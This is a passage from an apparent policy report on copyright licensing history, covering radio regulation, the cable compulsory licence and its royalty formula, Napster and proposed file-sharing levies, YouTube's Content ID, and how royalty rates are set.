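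Geography cannot be the whole explanation, because the broadcasters also lost in Congress. In 1924 they failed to win an exemption from paying songwriters, and a decade later they failed to weaken the penalties. In each of these disputes, the side that needed a new statute lost. Songwriters already had a performance right when radio arrived. Record companies did not, so they need a bill to pass, and the broadcasters' lobbying has been most effective at stopping bills.

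The imbalance was still visible in 2026. ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) reports that the American Music Fairness Act, which would make AM and FM stations pay royalties on recordings, had roughly a dozen co-sponsors, while a bill broadcasters wanted, which would require an AM radio in every new car, had 370. The head of the NAB said there had been "no movement" in talks over royalties. That year, 58 artists urged Congress to pass the royalty bill, and Houghton (2026), in *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*, put the royalties at risk at $300 million a year.

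The House passed the car-radio bill in September (Coats, 2026, *Radio Celebrates as House Passes AM For Every Vehicle Act*), and it was still awaiting final passage in mid-November (Coats, 2026, *Radio Races Capitol Hill's Lame Duck Clock to Pass AM Act*). But the missing royalty is becoming less important, because AM and FM radio's share of Americans' listening time fell from 51% in 2014 to 36% in 2024.

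### Permission to broadcast

The limits on station ownership came from the other regime, under which the government decides who may broadcast. WLW already had a federal licence when it played "Dreamy Melody". The Commerce Department had issued the licence under the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress wrote mainly for ships and telegraph messages. WLW needed this licence to transmit and separate permission from the publisher to use the song.

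The 1912 Act required every transmitter to have a licence but gave the Secretary of Commerce little power to refuse one. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the secretary had to license any qualified applicant, though he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference. The trade press already wanted a new law, and the January issue of Radio Broadcast (1923) carried an article called "The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation". Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, kept order for a while by assigning wavelengths and hours, but late in 1925 he stopped licensing new stations because he had none left to assign.

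A dispute with Zenith, which ran a station in Chicago, showed how little authority Hoover had. He had allowed the station two hours a week on a wavelength shared with a station in Denver. Zenith moved without permission to a wavelength that the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted, but in April 1926 a federal court ruled for Zenith, holding that the Act did not authorise the secretary to impose such restrictions. In July the Justice Department advised Hoover that he could not assign stations their own wavelengths or limit their power or hours.

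Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months. They broadcast on whatever frequencies they liked, and existing stations changed frequency and raised their power. The Supreme Court described the result in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943): "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." By early 1927 the country had about 730 stations and about 90 channels, or roughly eight stations per channel.

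Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February. It ended all existing licences after 60 days and created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to issue new ones. Applicants had to give up any claim to own a frequency and show that their stations would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A broadcasting licence lasted at most three years, and the commission could revoke it if the holder had lied in the application or broken the licence's terms or the commission's rules. The Act also made it a crime to broadcast without a licence.

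The commission could now close stations. In 1928 it ordered 164 of them to show why they should stay on the air. It rarely needed to revoke a licence, because it could decline to renew it. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who diagnosed listeners from their letters and prescribed medicines to them over the air. His broadcasts were not interfering with other stations. The Act forbade censorship, but an appeals court upheld the decision, reasoning that the commission could consider a station's past conduct.

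The power also extended to music. Rosenblatt and Singer report that through the 1930s regulators barred large stations from playing records, made others announce frequently that their music was recorded, and approved applicants faster if they promised not to play records. Congress had set up the agency to prevent interference, but it was now deciding how stations should entertain people. The Federal Communications Commission took over its work in 1934.

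### Why interference needed permits and music needed only payment

Two stations can play the same song at the same moment without spoiling it for each other's listeners. If a station doesn't pay, the songwriter loses money, and a fee makes up for that loss even if it arrives months later. ASCAP can license every station in the country, and the consent decree requires it to.

Two nearby stations on the same frequency can make each other impossible to hear, even if one pays the other for the right to transmit. Courts could have tried to charge each station for the interference it caused, but with eight stations to a channel they would have had to work out which transmitter had disrupted which programme on which night. Much of the loss also fell on listeners, who had paid the stations nothing and could not easily sue. It was simpler to decide beforehand who could transmit, on what frequency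 and with how much power. Harm to bystanders is also a concern with permits for releasing AI models.

That reasoning supports exclusive use of a frequency more strongly than it supports letting officials choose the user. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency because the *Tribune* had been there first. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the government could define rights to frequencies, sell them as it might sell land, and let buyers decide what to broadcast. His proposal would have removed the public-interest test that regulators used to close Brinkley's station. It would still have been a property rule, because a newcomer would have needed the holder's consent to transmit.

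## A royalty formula: cable television

Cable television began in the United States around 1950 to serve towns that broadcasts reached badly or not at all. An operator put up a tall antenna, amplified the signals it caught and sent them along a cable to households that paid a monthly fee. The stations had paid for the right to broadcast the programmes, but the cable operator paid nobody for them. In 1976 about 3,450 systems served 10.8 million homes, and subscribers had paid them some $770 million the year before, according to the House committee report in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, an official edition of the copyright statute.

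Cable systems send programmes along a wire rather than over the airwaves, so the argument for radio permits hardly applied to them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted cable anyway to protect local stations, but the courts held that cable operators owed nothing under copyright law. Operators wanted relief from the FCC's restrictions, while programme owners wanted a new statute. The eventual settlement was a compulsory licence with a price set by formula.

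### Two victories in the Supreme Court

Fortnightly Corporation ran cable systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, where hills blocked most signals. It carried five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away and charged subscribers $3.75 to $5 a month. In 1960 about 7,900 of Clarksburg's 11,442 occupied homes subscribed. United Artists had licensed films to those stations, and several of the licenses expressly ruled out cable. It sued Fortnightly for performing the films without permission and won in the lower courts.

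The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968). The appeals court had asked how much the operator did to bring about the viewing. Justice Stewart objected that under this test a landlord with a shared antenna, or even a television manufacturer, might be an infringer. He asked instead what function the system served. *Remick* and later cases had treated broadcasters as performers and their audiences as viewers. Broadcasters choose programmes and send them out to the public, whereas a cable system carries whatever its antenna receives, unedited. A householder who ran a cable to an antenna on a hill would not be performing, and Stewart thought the same was true when a business owned the antenna.

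The government had proposed a compromise in which cable systems would count as performers but have an implied licence to carry a station within the station's normal range. Stewart left that to Congress. Justice Fortas, the only dissenter, relied on a 1931 decision that held a hotel liable for piping a radio broadcast to its rooms. He added that a system carrying a station beyond the station's normal range does something no household antenna could do.

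Such long-distance carriage was the main issue in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974). Teleprompter's system in Farmington, New Mexico, imported a Los Angeles station, although 113 other stations were reportedly as close or closer. Programme owners argued that such imports damaged the market for repeats. A producer seldom recovers the cost of a programme from its first showing, and later sells repeats to stations city by city. A station in Farmington will pay less for a film its viewers have already seen on the Los Angeles station.

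The appeals court had held that cable systems could freely carry local signals but not distant ones. Stewart, again writing for the majority, rejected that distinction. He reasoned that advertisers pay for television according to audience size, so a station with extra viewers in a distant town could charge more for commercials and pay more for programmes. This is doubtful for local advertising, because a Los Angeles car dealer gains little from viewers in New Mexico. Stewart acknowledged in a footnote that the trial court had made no findings on the point, but he thought it had little bearing on whether cable systems "performed". In dissent, Justice Douglas, joined by the Chief Justice, called carrying distant signals piracy.

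### The 1971 agreement

The FCC kept cable operators from making full use of this freedom. In 1966 it barred systems in the 100 largest television markets from importing distant stations unless they showed at a hearing that the imports would serve the public interest. It feared that local stations, especially new ones, would lose their audiences. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable a week before it decided *Fortnightly*. Later in 1968 the FCC proposed requiring operators in large markets to get the originating station's permission, and stopped holding the hearings. Most city households could already receive the local stations with an ordinary antenna, so without imports a cable company had little to sell them.

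In November 1971 the trade associations for cable operators, broadcasters and programme owners accepted a compromise brokered by Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, and Dean Burch, the FCC's chairman. It became known as the consensus agreement.

Cable operators agreed to support a law that would make them pay copyright royalties but exempt existing independent systems with fewer than 3,500 subscribers. They also agreed to black out imported syndicated programmes (those sold station by station) in the 50 largest markets for a year after a programme's first sale anywhere in the country, and while a local station held an exclusive contract for it.

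Broadcasters gave up the near-total ban on importing distant stations into large cities, where cable systems could now bring in at least two. Programme owners would have to accept a compulsory licence for the stations that the FCC's plan allowed, and an arbitrator would set the fees if they and the cable operators could not agree.

The FCC put the import and blackout rules into effect in 1972, but the royalties needed an act of Congress, which took four more years. In the meantime *Teleprompter* gave cable operators the legal right to import distant programmes for free. They still had good reasons to accept a statute, because the FCC could still tighten its rules again and the justices had invited Congress to change the law. A cabinet committee under Whitehead had also recommended in January 1974 that a statute give operators a blanket licence for the broadcasts they carried, because existing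 policy had led them to expect one.

### Section 111, step by step

Congress created the licence in section 111 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The House committee thought it impractical for every cable system to negotiate with every programme owner. The Senate's bill charged systems a percentage of receipts without distinguishing local from distant stations. The House committee generally followed a joint proposal from the cable and film industries to charge for distant stations, which revived a distinction the Supreme Court had rejected two years earlier.

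The committee reasoned that carrying a local station does not hurt programme owners, because they have already sold the rights for that area. Carrying network programmes does not hurt them either, because a national network pays for its programmes on the understanding that they will reach the whole country. In the committee's view, the harm comes from non-network programmes, such as old films and repeats, that a cable system takes into an area where nobody has bought the rights.

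A cable system is a facility that receives broadcast signals and sends them to paying subscribers by "wires, cables, microwave, or other communications channels". It can use the licence for any station that FCC rules allow it to carry. With narrow exceptions, it must relay broadcasts as they happen, and it may not alter the programmes or replace the commercials. Twice a year it reports its stations, subscribers and receipts to the Copyright Office and pays the royalty. An operator that wilfully or repeatedly carries stations without reporting and paying is liable for infringement.

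The ban on replacing commercials protected broadcasters as well as programme owners. The committee worried that an operator who sold its own advertising on an imported channel would compete with local stations without paying comparable programme costs. This fits Wu's view that compulsory licences have more to do with managing competition between distributors than with encouraging authors to create.

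A station is distant for subscribers who live outside its local service area, which depends mainly on the station's television market and the reach of its signal. If a cable system has subscribers both inside and outside that area, only the receipts from those outside count towards the royalty for that station.

Each distant station has a weight, called its distant signal equivalent. An independent station counts as 1, and a network affiliate or a non-commercial educational station counts as ¼. The committee chose the lower figure for affiliates because non-network programmes made up about 25% of the viewing on those stations.

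The main royalty formula applies to cable systems that receive at least $527,600 in six months for the basic service that includes broadcast stations, not counting fees for extra film channels. These systems pay 1.064% of those receipts for the first distant signal equivalent, 0.701% for each of the next three, and 0.330% for each one after that.

Suppose a system receives $1 million in six months, all from subscribers who live outside the local areas of the three independent stations it carries.

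| Distant station | Weight | Rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First independent | 1 | 1.064% | $10,640 |
| Second independent | 1 | 0.701% | $7,010 |
| Third independent | 1 | 0.701% | $7,010 |
| Total | 3 | 2.466% | $24,660 |

The system also pays a $725 filing fee, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2026). At the Act's original rates of 0.675% and 0.425%, the royalty would have been $15,250. Adding a distant network affiliate would raise the current royalty by $1,752.50, charged at a quarter of the 0.701% rate. A system of this size owes the minimum of 1.064% even if it carries no distant stations, so the first independent station adds nothing to its bill.

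Smaller systems pay much less, regardless of how many distant stations they carry. A system with receipts of $200,000 owes $681. One just under the $527,600 threshold owes about $3,960, but if it reaches the threshold while carrying three distant independent stations, it owes about $13,000.

The royalty rises with the industry's income, and Congress provided for a public body to adjust the rates. The committee expected the licence to raise about $8.7 million a year, or 81 cents per subscriber. The fund for 2023 stood at $214.3 million in September 2025, according to the Allocation Phase Parties' *Motion for Partial Distribution of 2023 Cable Funds* (2026). That is about 25 times the committee's estimate, while consumer prices rose a little more than fivefold.

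### Disputes over the money and the formula

The formula sets how much each cable system pays, but not each programme owner's share of the money. Federal royalty judges decide the shares when the claimants cannot agree. The claimants include film and television producers, sports leagues, local stations, public television, religious broadcasters, songwriters' societies and Canadian programme owners. They have no common measure of what a football match is worth to a cable system compared with a sermon or an old film.

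In August 2026 these groups jointly asked the judges to release 40% of the 2023 royalties early. For the main part of the fund, they proposed 24.8% for the producers and other programme suppliers, 22.3% for public television and smaller shares for the rest. They derived these figures from the judges' division of earlier royalties, which was still on appeal. Each group reserved the right to ask for more later.

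Claimants may even have to return royalties they have already received. In July 2026 the Copyright Office's licensing staff told several groups to return alleged overpayments from as far back as 2004. Broadcasters and music societies, filing together as the Interested Parties (2026), objected that they had not been allowed to see the order behind the demand. The music societies added that the amount demanded from them for one fund was nearly ten times the total they had ever received from it.

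Another problem is that Congress designed the formula around FCC rules that no longer exist. In 1980 the FCC voted to abolish its limits on distant stations and its blackout rules for syndicated programmes, and the repeal took effect in June 1981. Programme owners had accepted low royalties when those rules limited the distant programming that cable systems could import, so in 1982 the tribunal that then set the rates added two charges to compensate them.

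Both charges remain in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Adjustment of Royalty Fee for Cable Compulsory License*. A large system must pay 3.75% of receipts, instead of the ordinary rate, for a distant independent station that the FCC would not have let it carry on 24 June 1981. If one of the three stations in the example were such a station, the royalty would rise from $24,660 to $55,150 (1.064% + 0.701% + 3.75%). Operators must therefore still work out what the 1981 rules would have allowed. The board later added a surcharge for some sports broadcasts, based on a blackout rule that the FCC dropped in 2014.

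### Whether cable still needs the licence

In a 2011 report, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress set a date for phasing out the licence, beginning with distant stations. Cable was no longer a new industry that might fail if it had to bargain, and operators had long bought channels such as CNN and ESPN by contract. The owner of a cable channel obtains the rights to everything on the channel and sells it whole, so operators do not have to find the owner of each programme. The Office thought broadcasters could do the same by buying cable rights along with broadcast rights. Since 1992, commercial stations have generally been able to refuse to let cable companies carry their signals, or charge for it, so many already negotiate with those companies.

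One argument for keeping the licence is that, under their current contracts, stations often hold the rights to a film or a repeat for their own area only, and cannot pass on rights they do not own. Cable systems relay the broadcast live, so one missing permission would leave a gap in the schedule, and each programme owner could hold out for more money. Viewers might lose stations while everyone renegotiated. For a rural system that owes a few hundred dollars every six months, negotiating could easily cost more than the royalty.

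These arguments are much stronger for the rural system than for a national company that already negotiates with the owners of many channels. Congress has not adopted the recommendation, and the licence still covers both.

### Aereo and the limits of the licence

Later companies have had trouble getting the same terms. In a regulation that took effect in January 1994, the U.S. Copyright Office ruled that services sending television to subscribers by microwave were not cable systems. Congress overrode the regulation in October 1994 by adding the word "microwave" to the definition in section 111.

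Aereo, which launched in New York in 2012, streamed local television over the internet for about $8 a month. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse and assigned one to each subscriber who wanted to watch a programme. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers performed the programmes, much as cable operators had argued in the 1960s.

In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three. The majority found the statute's wording unclear on its own, but noted that Congress had rewritten it in 1976 largely to overturn *Fortnightly*. It concluded that Aereo's service was so similar to early cable television that Aereo, too, was performing the programmes.

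Aereo then asked for the compulsory licence, arguing that a company similar enough to a cable system to owe royalties should be able to pay the cable rate. The Copyright Office refused in July 2014 because it considered internet services outside section 111. A federal judge in New York agreed in October, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Cable operators could keep signing up customers while they negotiated because the courts allowed them to use the programmes for free. By the time Aereo offered to pay, it had already lost in court, and the broadcasters had little reason to offer it a deal.

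## Lawsuits, rejected levies and private licences: file sharing

Napster, whose software let people copy music from one another's computers, offered to pay after losing in court, as Aereo later did. In 2001 it asked a federal appeals court for a compulsory royalty and offered the record industry $1 billion, but the judges and the record companies both refused. Scholars and campaigners then proposed ways to legalise file sharing and pay for it. The French National Assembly briefly approved one, but none became law. The record companies shut down the main services through lawsuits and sold their music through companies they chose to license.

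The owners of recordings kept their right to refuse to license file sharing, whereas a statutory rate settled the disputes over player pianos and cable television.

### Napster's index

Until the late 1990s, a song copied from a CD took too long to send over most home internet connections. The MP3 format cut the song's file size by as much as 90%. A three-minute song then took seven or eight minutes to send over a dial-up line, down from an hour and a quarter, according to Rosenblatt and Singer. People still had to find someone who had the song they wanted. Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker solved that problem with Napster, which they launched in June 1999.

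The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes how Napster worked. A user kept MP3 files in a folder, and Napster's software sent their names to the company's servers, which indexed the files that connected users were offering. Another user searched for an artist or title, and the server returned a list of matching file names. When that user picked one, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that held it. The two computers then connected directly and copied the song, so no music passed through Napster's servers. In *Testimony of Manus Cooney*, a Napster vice president put the number of installations at more than 80 million, with a peak of more than 1.8 million people connected at once.

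A group of record companies sued Napster in December 1999, accusing it of helping its users infringe copyright. Napster relied on a 1984 ruling in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell its Betamax video recorder even though some buyers used it to infringe. The Court reasoned that the recorder also had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

The Ninth Circuit agreed that it could not hold Napster liable merely for running a network that people might misuse. But Napster's servers handled every search, whereas Sony had no control over a recorder once it was in someone's home. The judges found that the record companies would probably win on two grounds, both of which depended on Napster's index. The first was that Napster knew about particular infringing files and kept helping people get them. The industry's trade association had notified it of more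 than 12,000 such files, and Parker had written that the company needed to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music". The second was that Napster could search its index and expel users, but stood to profit from not doing so because more music attracted more users.

Napster argued that file sharing promoted music, as radio stations had once argued that broadcasts promoted sheet music. According to Cooney, two-thirds of users said they used the service to try songs before buying. The trial judge gave more weight to the record companies' studies, which found that CD sales had fallen among college students. The appeals court thought that even a rise in CD sales would not have excused Napster. The record companies were also preparing to sell downloads, and would struggle to do so while Napster's users gave away the same songs.

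### The billion-dollar offer

Napster asked the court to order it to pay a royalty rather than to stop the infringement. The judges refused, calling this an "easy out" that would have ended the record companies' right to refuse Napster a licence.

Some commentators thought Congress should create a compulsory licence for file sharing. FindLaw's *Verizon's Solution in the Napster Debate* argued that the jukebox and cable industries would have found it much harder to establish themselves without such licences. But Congress created the cable licence after programme owners had lost in court, whereas the record companies had just won and did not need a statute.

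Napster then offered the industry $1 billion over five years, which it hoped to raise from subscriptions. Out-Law News reported planned prices of $2.95 to $9.95 a month. It also said Napster had bargaining power because, if damages put the company out of business, its users could move to services such as Gnutella, which the music industry would find almost impossible to control. The analyst Phil Leigh made a similar prediction in Streaming Media's *Napster Offers Record Industry $1bn Through Subscription Model* and said the offer gave record companies a brief chance to control Napster's users. The record companies rejected the offer, and Napster closed its file-sharing service later that year.

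### Networks without an index

Leigh was right about the users. Programmers had already begun to build networks that worked without a central index. Gnutella and FastTrack distributed the record of who had which file across users' computers. Searches were less efficient, but no company held a list of infringing files that a court could order it to clean up. Some companies also moved out of easy reach of American courts. The owner of Kazaa, which used FastTrack, incorporated in the Pacific nation of Vanuatu, and Grokster was based on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

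This design worked as a legal defence at first, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster in 2004. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling the following year. Justice Souter (2005) wrote in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and takes active steps to that end. Grokster had marketed its software to Napster's users, and its revenue grew with the volume of file sharing. Under this test, a company that had designed its network to avoid knowing about infringement could still lose because of its advertisements and internal messages.

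The record industry then wrote to the remaining services, and most closed. iMesh, which had settled a lawsuit in 2004, tried to become legal by blocking copyrighted songs and offering to sell them for 99 cents each, but few people used it. LimeWire kept going until October 2010, when a federal judge ordered it to shut down, and it later agreed to pay the record companies $105 million. That would have covered damages for only 700 songs at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each.

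The law has since become more favourable to companies whose customers infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes how a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It held that knowing about infringement does not make a company liable unless it also encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. This weakens the part of the Napster ruling that relied on what the company knew. Napster might well still lose on the other ground, because the Supreme Court did not change the rule for companies that profit directly from infringement they could stop.

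### Lawsuits against users and the evidence on enforcement

While Grokster was winning in the lower courts, the record companies also sued the people who shared files. They began with four students in April 2003 and filed 261 suits in September. *Sharing and Stealing*, an article from the early years of the campaign, reported more than 5,000 defendants.

*Sharing and Stealing Copyright Issues* also lists suits against software makers and internet providers, so the industry pursued almost everyone involved in a download. A person who had shared 1,000 songs faced statutory damages of at least $750,000.

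Lawsuits against individuals failed to curb file sharing, according to *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament that reviews the research on enforcement. When France and Sweden announced tougher laws, music sales rose, but the gains typically vanished within six months. Authorities closed or blocked particular services, but others quickly replaced them.

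Researchers disagree about how the copying affected sales. Some of the studies Peukert cites found a negligible effect, or even a positive one as people recommended what they had downloaded. Others found that it reduced sales by between 3.5% and 64%. These studies cover music, films and software at different times, so they are not all estimates of the same number. But a legislator who wanted to set a levy equal to the industry's losses would still have had no agreed figure to start from.

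Enforcement probably affected companies more than users. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that copyright law gave owners enough leverage to make services such as Spotify and YouTube negotiate. Users could easily switch from one free program to another, but a business that wanted investors and advertisers could not keep moving to new jurisdictions to avoid enforcement.

### The levy Congress did pass

American law already had a levy on copying music at home when Napster appeared, but it did not cover the machines used for file sharing. The record industry had sought such a levy since cassette recorders became widespread. Bills introduced in 1982 would have legalised home taping in return for a charge of up to 25% of a recorder's wholesale price and a levy on cassettes that would have raised the price of a good 90-minute tape by about 30%. The electronics industry defeated the bills.

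The industry tried again after Sony introduced digital audio tape in 1987. People could copy a digital tape over and over without the loss of quality that came with each copy of an ordinary cassette. This time manufacturers had a reason to compromise, because they wanted to sell the new recorders without the threat of lawsuits. The result was the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

The Act required manufacturers and importers to pay 2% of the price they charged for a digital audio recorder, within fixed limits, and 3% for blank digital media. Each recorder had to contain a copy-control system that let its owner make a digital copy of a CD but not a further digital copy from that copy. In return, copyright owners could not sue over these devices or over consumers' non-commercial use of them to copy music.

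The levy was $6 on a recorder that the manufacturer sold for $300. Music publishers and songwriters split $2 equally. Of the other $4, record companies received about $2.30, featured performers about $1.54, and session musicians and backing singers 16 cents.

The Act's levy and copy controls did not apply to computers. The Act covered only devices whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for making private copies of music, and people buy computers for many other purposes. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that even the Rio, a portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it took its songs from a computer's hard drive. Two years later Napster argued that the Act protected its users, but the same court said the Act did not cover downloads to hard drives.

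Congress had tied the payment to a particular kind of machine, but digital tape never caught on with consumers, and listeners moved to another kind. Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the Act had virtually no impact on the industry.

### Plans to legalise file sharing

Several proposals tried to avoid that mistake by charging for a wider range of products. *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free P2P File-Swapping and Remixing* (Netanel, 2002) proposed a levy on goods and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access, MP3 players and blank discs. People could then share and adapt works freely for noncommercial purposes, and the money would go to copyright owners according to how popular their works were.

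Another law professor, Fisher (2004), proposed in *Promises to Keep* paying for music and films through taxes. He introduces the idea with a landowner whose friend suggests building a lighthouse to warn ships off a reef. A lighthouse helps every passing ship, whether or not its captain has paid, so private owners may not find it worth building. Recorded music had become similar, because people could easily get it without paying.

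Under Fisher's plan, a songwriter or record company would register each work with the government and receive an identifying number. The government would raise money through income tax or taxes on devices and internet access. An agency would estimate how often people played each registered work and divide the money accordingly. Copying would become legal. The amounts below are invented to show how the money would flow.

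| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 100 million households pay $10 a year | $1 billion |
| The agency spends 10% on administration | $100 million |
| Money left for copyright owners | $900 million |
| Plays of all registered songs | 300 billion |
| Payment for each play | 0.3 cents |
| Payment for a song with 10 million plays | $30,000 |

A household that never listened to music would pay the same $10 as one that played it all day. As with a blanket licence, an extra play would cost nothing, which is good for access but makes cheating easy. Someone who programmed computers to play a song 10 million times would collect $30,000 from everyone else's share. Even if plays were counted honestly, a song playing in an empty kitchen would earn as much as one that somebody had waited all week to hear.

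Fisher warns in his chapter in H2O's online casebook *Digital copyright* that a government choosing which projects to reward with public money may use that power "unwisely or repressively". Paying by the number of plays would reduce this danger, because officials would not judge the music. They would still decide how much money to raise and how to count plays.

In 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a scheme meant to avoid both taxes and compulsion. The music industry would form a collecting society and offer file sharers a blanket licence for about $5 a month. Subscribers could use any software they liked, and the society would divide the fees according to how popular each song was, much as ASCAP does for radio. Copyright owners could still sue people who shared files without subscribing.

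During a debate on a copyright bill in December 2005, the French National Assembly voted 30 to 28 for a "licence globale", with most of its 577 members absent. The licence would have let internet subscribers who chose to pay a monthly fee download works for their own use, and copyright owners could not have refused.

### Why the plans failed

Netanel's and Fisher's plans required Congress to take away copyright owners' right to refuse permission just as record companies were successfully enforcing it in court. The plans also required electronics firms and internet providers to accept new charges on their products, and similar firms had already defeated the cassette levy. Users would have gained the most, but they could already get the music free, so they had little reason to campaign for a tax.

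The Electronic Frontier Foundation's plan required no new tax, but it depended on the record companies' consent. Under the plan, five dollars would buy a month of unlimited copying, while the same amount would buy about five songs from Apple's new online store. A company hoping to build a business on individual sales would not want to offer its whole catalogue for that price. Copyright owners who didn't join could still sue, so a licence without all the major companies would have left subscribers at risk of lawsuits.

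The French government, record companies and film producers opposed the licence globale, although some performers' societies supported it. The Assembly reversed itself in March 2006. Three years later France adopted a law under which repeat file sharers could lose their internet connections.

Similar proposals appeared elsewhere. *Levies an copyright enforcement mechanisms* describes a plan on the Isle of Man, announced in January 2009, under which broadband subscribers would pay £1 a month for unlimited downloads, even from pirate sites. If all 80,000 residents had paid, the plan would have raised £960,000 a year. A Brazilian coalition of artists, producers and academics later proposed a 3% charge on monthly broadband bills. Neither plan gave the large record companies a reason to give up control of their catalogues in bigger markets.

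### What drew users back

The record companies' own online services did badly at first. In late 2001 they launched pressplay and MusicNet, but each carried only the catalogues of the companies taking part. Customers had to know which company had released a song before looking for it, which Napster had never required.

Apple's iTunes Music Store, which opened in April 2003, was much easier to use. It sold songs for 99 cents each, and they worked with Apple's iPod music player. In the panel discussion *What's Past Is Prologue*, Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues (2025) recalled that part of Napster's appeal had been that people who wanted one song no longer had to buy a whole CD, and Apple's store offered the same convenience. The major record companies treated the store as an experiment and at first let Apple offer it only to Macintosh owners, who were then a small part of the market. They agreed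 to a Windows version that October.

Subscription services offered a range of music closer to Napster's. Rhapsody had licences from all the major record companies by July 2002, but few people wanted to pay about $10 a month to listen at a desk. Streaming became more attractive with smartphones, faster mobile networks and Spotify's free version, which reached the United States in 2011. Peukert reports that unlicensed music consumption has fallen continuously since 2010, while unlicensed viewing of films and television was slower to decline. The timing suggests that good licensed services did more than the lawsuits to reduce unlicensed music consumption, although LimeWire's closure in 2010 may also have helped.

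Statutory licensing did play a part in this recovery, because the compulsory licence that began with piano rolls still covered the compositions in downloads. On the panel, Bobby Rosenbloom, a lawyer who represents digital music services, called this one reason new formats had survived, since record companies and publishers have never agreed on how much each side's rights are worth. A statutory licence also covered recordings on internet radio, but none covered recordings on services that let listeners choose their songs, so Apple and Spotify needed the record companies' consent.

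The record companies used that position to control how services used their music, as well as the price. Gary Greenstein, who has represented both record companies and streaming services, told the panel that early licences permitted only a very specific kind of use. A service that wanted to bundle its subscription with a phone contract, or store songs on a new phone before sale, had to return to the record companies and pay more. A levy would not have given them this power, which helps explain why they preferred private deals even when a levy might have brought in money sooner.

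### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube, which launched in 2005, reached a different bargain because the law gave it more protection than Napster had. It stored videos that its users uploaded containing other people's music, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives services that host users' files a safe harbour. A service does not have to pay damages for what its users upload if it removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains, bans repeat infringers and meets certain other conditions. It also does not have to search for infringement.

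Removing videos one complaint at a time was slow for copyright owners, and another copy often appeared the next day. Warner Music's 2006 deal with YouTube used a newer system, which became known as Content ID. The copyright owner supplies a recording, and YouTube's software computes a "fingerprint", a set of numbers that describes how it sounds. The software does the same for each new upload and compares the results. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video or leave it up and take a share of the advertising revenue.

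By 2021 the system had processed hundreds of millions of claims, according to Peukert, and owners had chosen to make money from more than 90% of them. A father who posts a video of his daughter dancing to a hit song does not need to ask permission, and the song's owner may earn a few cents from it. The system does much of what the levy proposals were meant to do, but a private company runs it and decides who may use it. Peukert notes concerns that such systems favour large copyright owners. The software also recognises only the recording, so it cannot detect whether a video insults the singer.

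Record companies complain that YouTube pays much less than Spotify. They call the difference the "value gap" and blame the safe harbour. A record company that rejects Spotify's terms can keep its songs off the service, but if it rejects YouTube's terms, users can still upload the songs and it must keep finding and reporting the copies. The entertainment company Viacom challenged this arrangement in 2007 with a $1 billion lawsuit, but a trial court ruled for YouTube in 2013, and the companies settled the next year.

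In 2019 the European Union made services like YouTube responsible for obtaining licences for what their users upload. Rosenblatt and Singer, citing a music publishers' trade body, report that the main result has been higher royalty rates in the deals that followed.

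## Setting the rate and dividing the money

In a private deal such as YouTube's with Warner, the two sides agree on a price, but a third party has to set the rate for a compulsory licence. After the long freeze at two cents, the Copyright Act of 1976 gave that job to a new agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, which could adjust rates without a new law.

### From tribunal to royalty judges

Congress abolished the tribunal in 1993 because its workload did not justify the cost of three full-time commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Copyright Royalty and Distribution Reform Act of 2004*. Temporary panels of three professional arbitrators replaced it. When owners and users could not agree on a rate, a panel heard evidence and recommended one to the Librarian of Congress, whose library includes the Copyright Office. The Librarian had to accept the recommendation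 unless it was arbitrary or contrary to copyright law, and either side could then appeal to a federal court.

The companies and owners in each case paid the arbitrators' costs, so small businesses could seldom afford to dispute their royalties. In 2004 Congress replaced the panels with permanent officials. The Federal Register's *Copyright Royalty Judges* describes them as making up the Copyright Royalty Board. They set the rates for several compulsory licences and decide how to divide some of the money, including the cable royalties. The Board usually sets terms for an entire industry, unlike ASCAP's rate court, which settles disputes between one society and its customers.

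### Policy aims or market price

Congress has given these bodies two standards for setting rates. The older one, in section 801(b) of the Copyright Act, listed policy aims. A rate should make creative works widely available, give owners a fair return and users a fair income, and reflect what each side contributed in creativity, technology, investment and risk. It should also avoid disrupting the industries involved.

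Under the newer instruction, the rate-setter estimates the price that most willing buyers and willing sellers would have agreed on in a market. The rate-setter imagines that there is no compulsory licence, so the owner could refuse.

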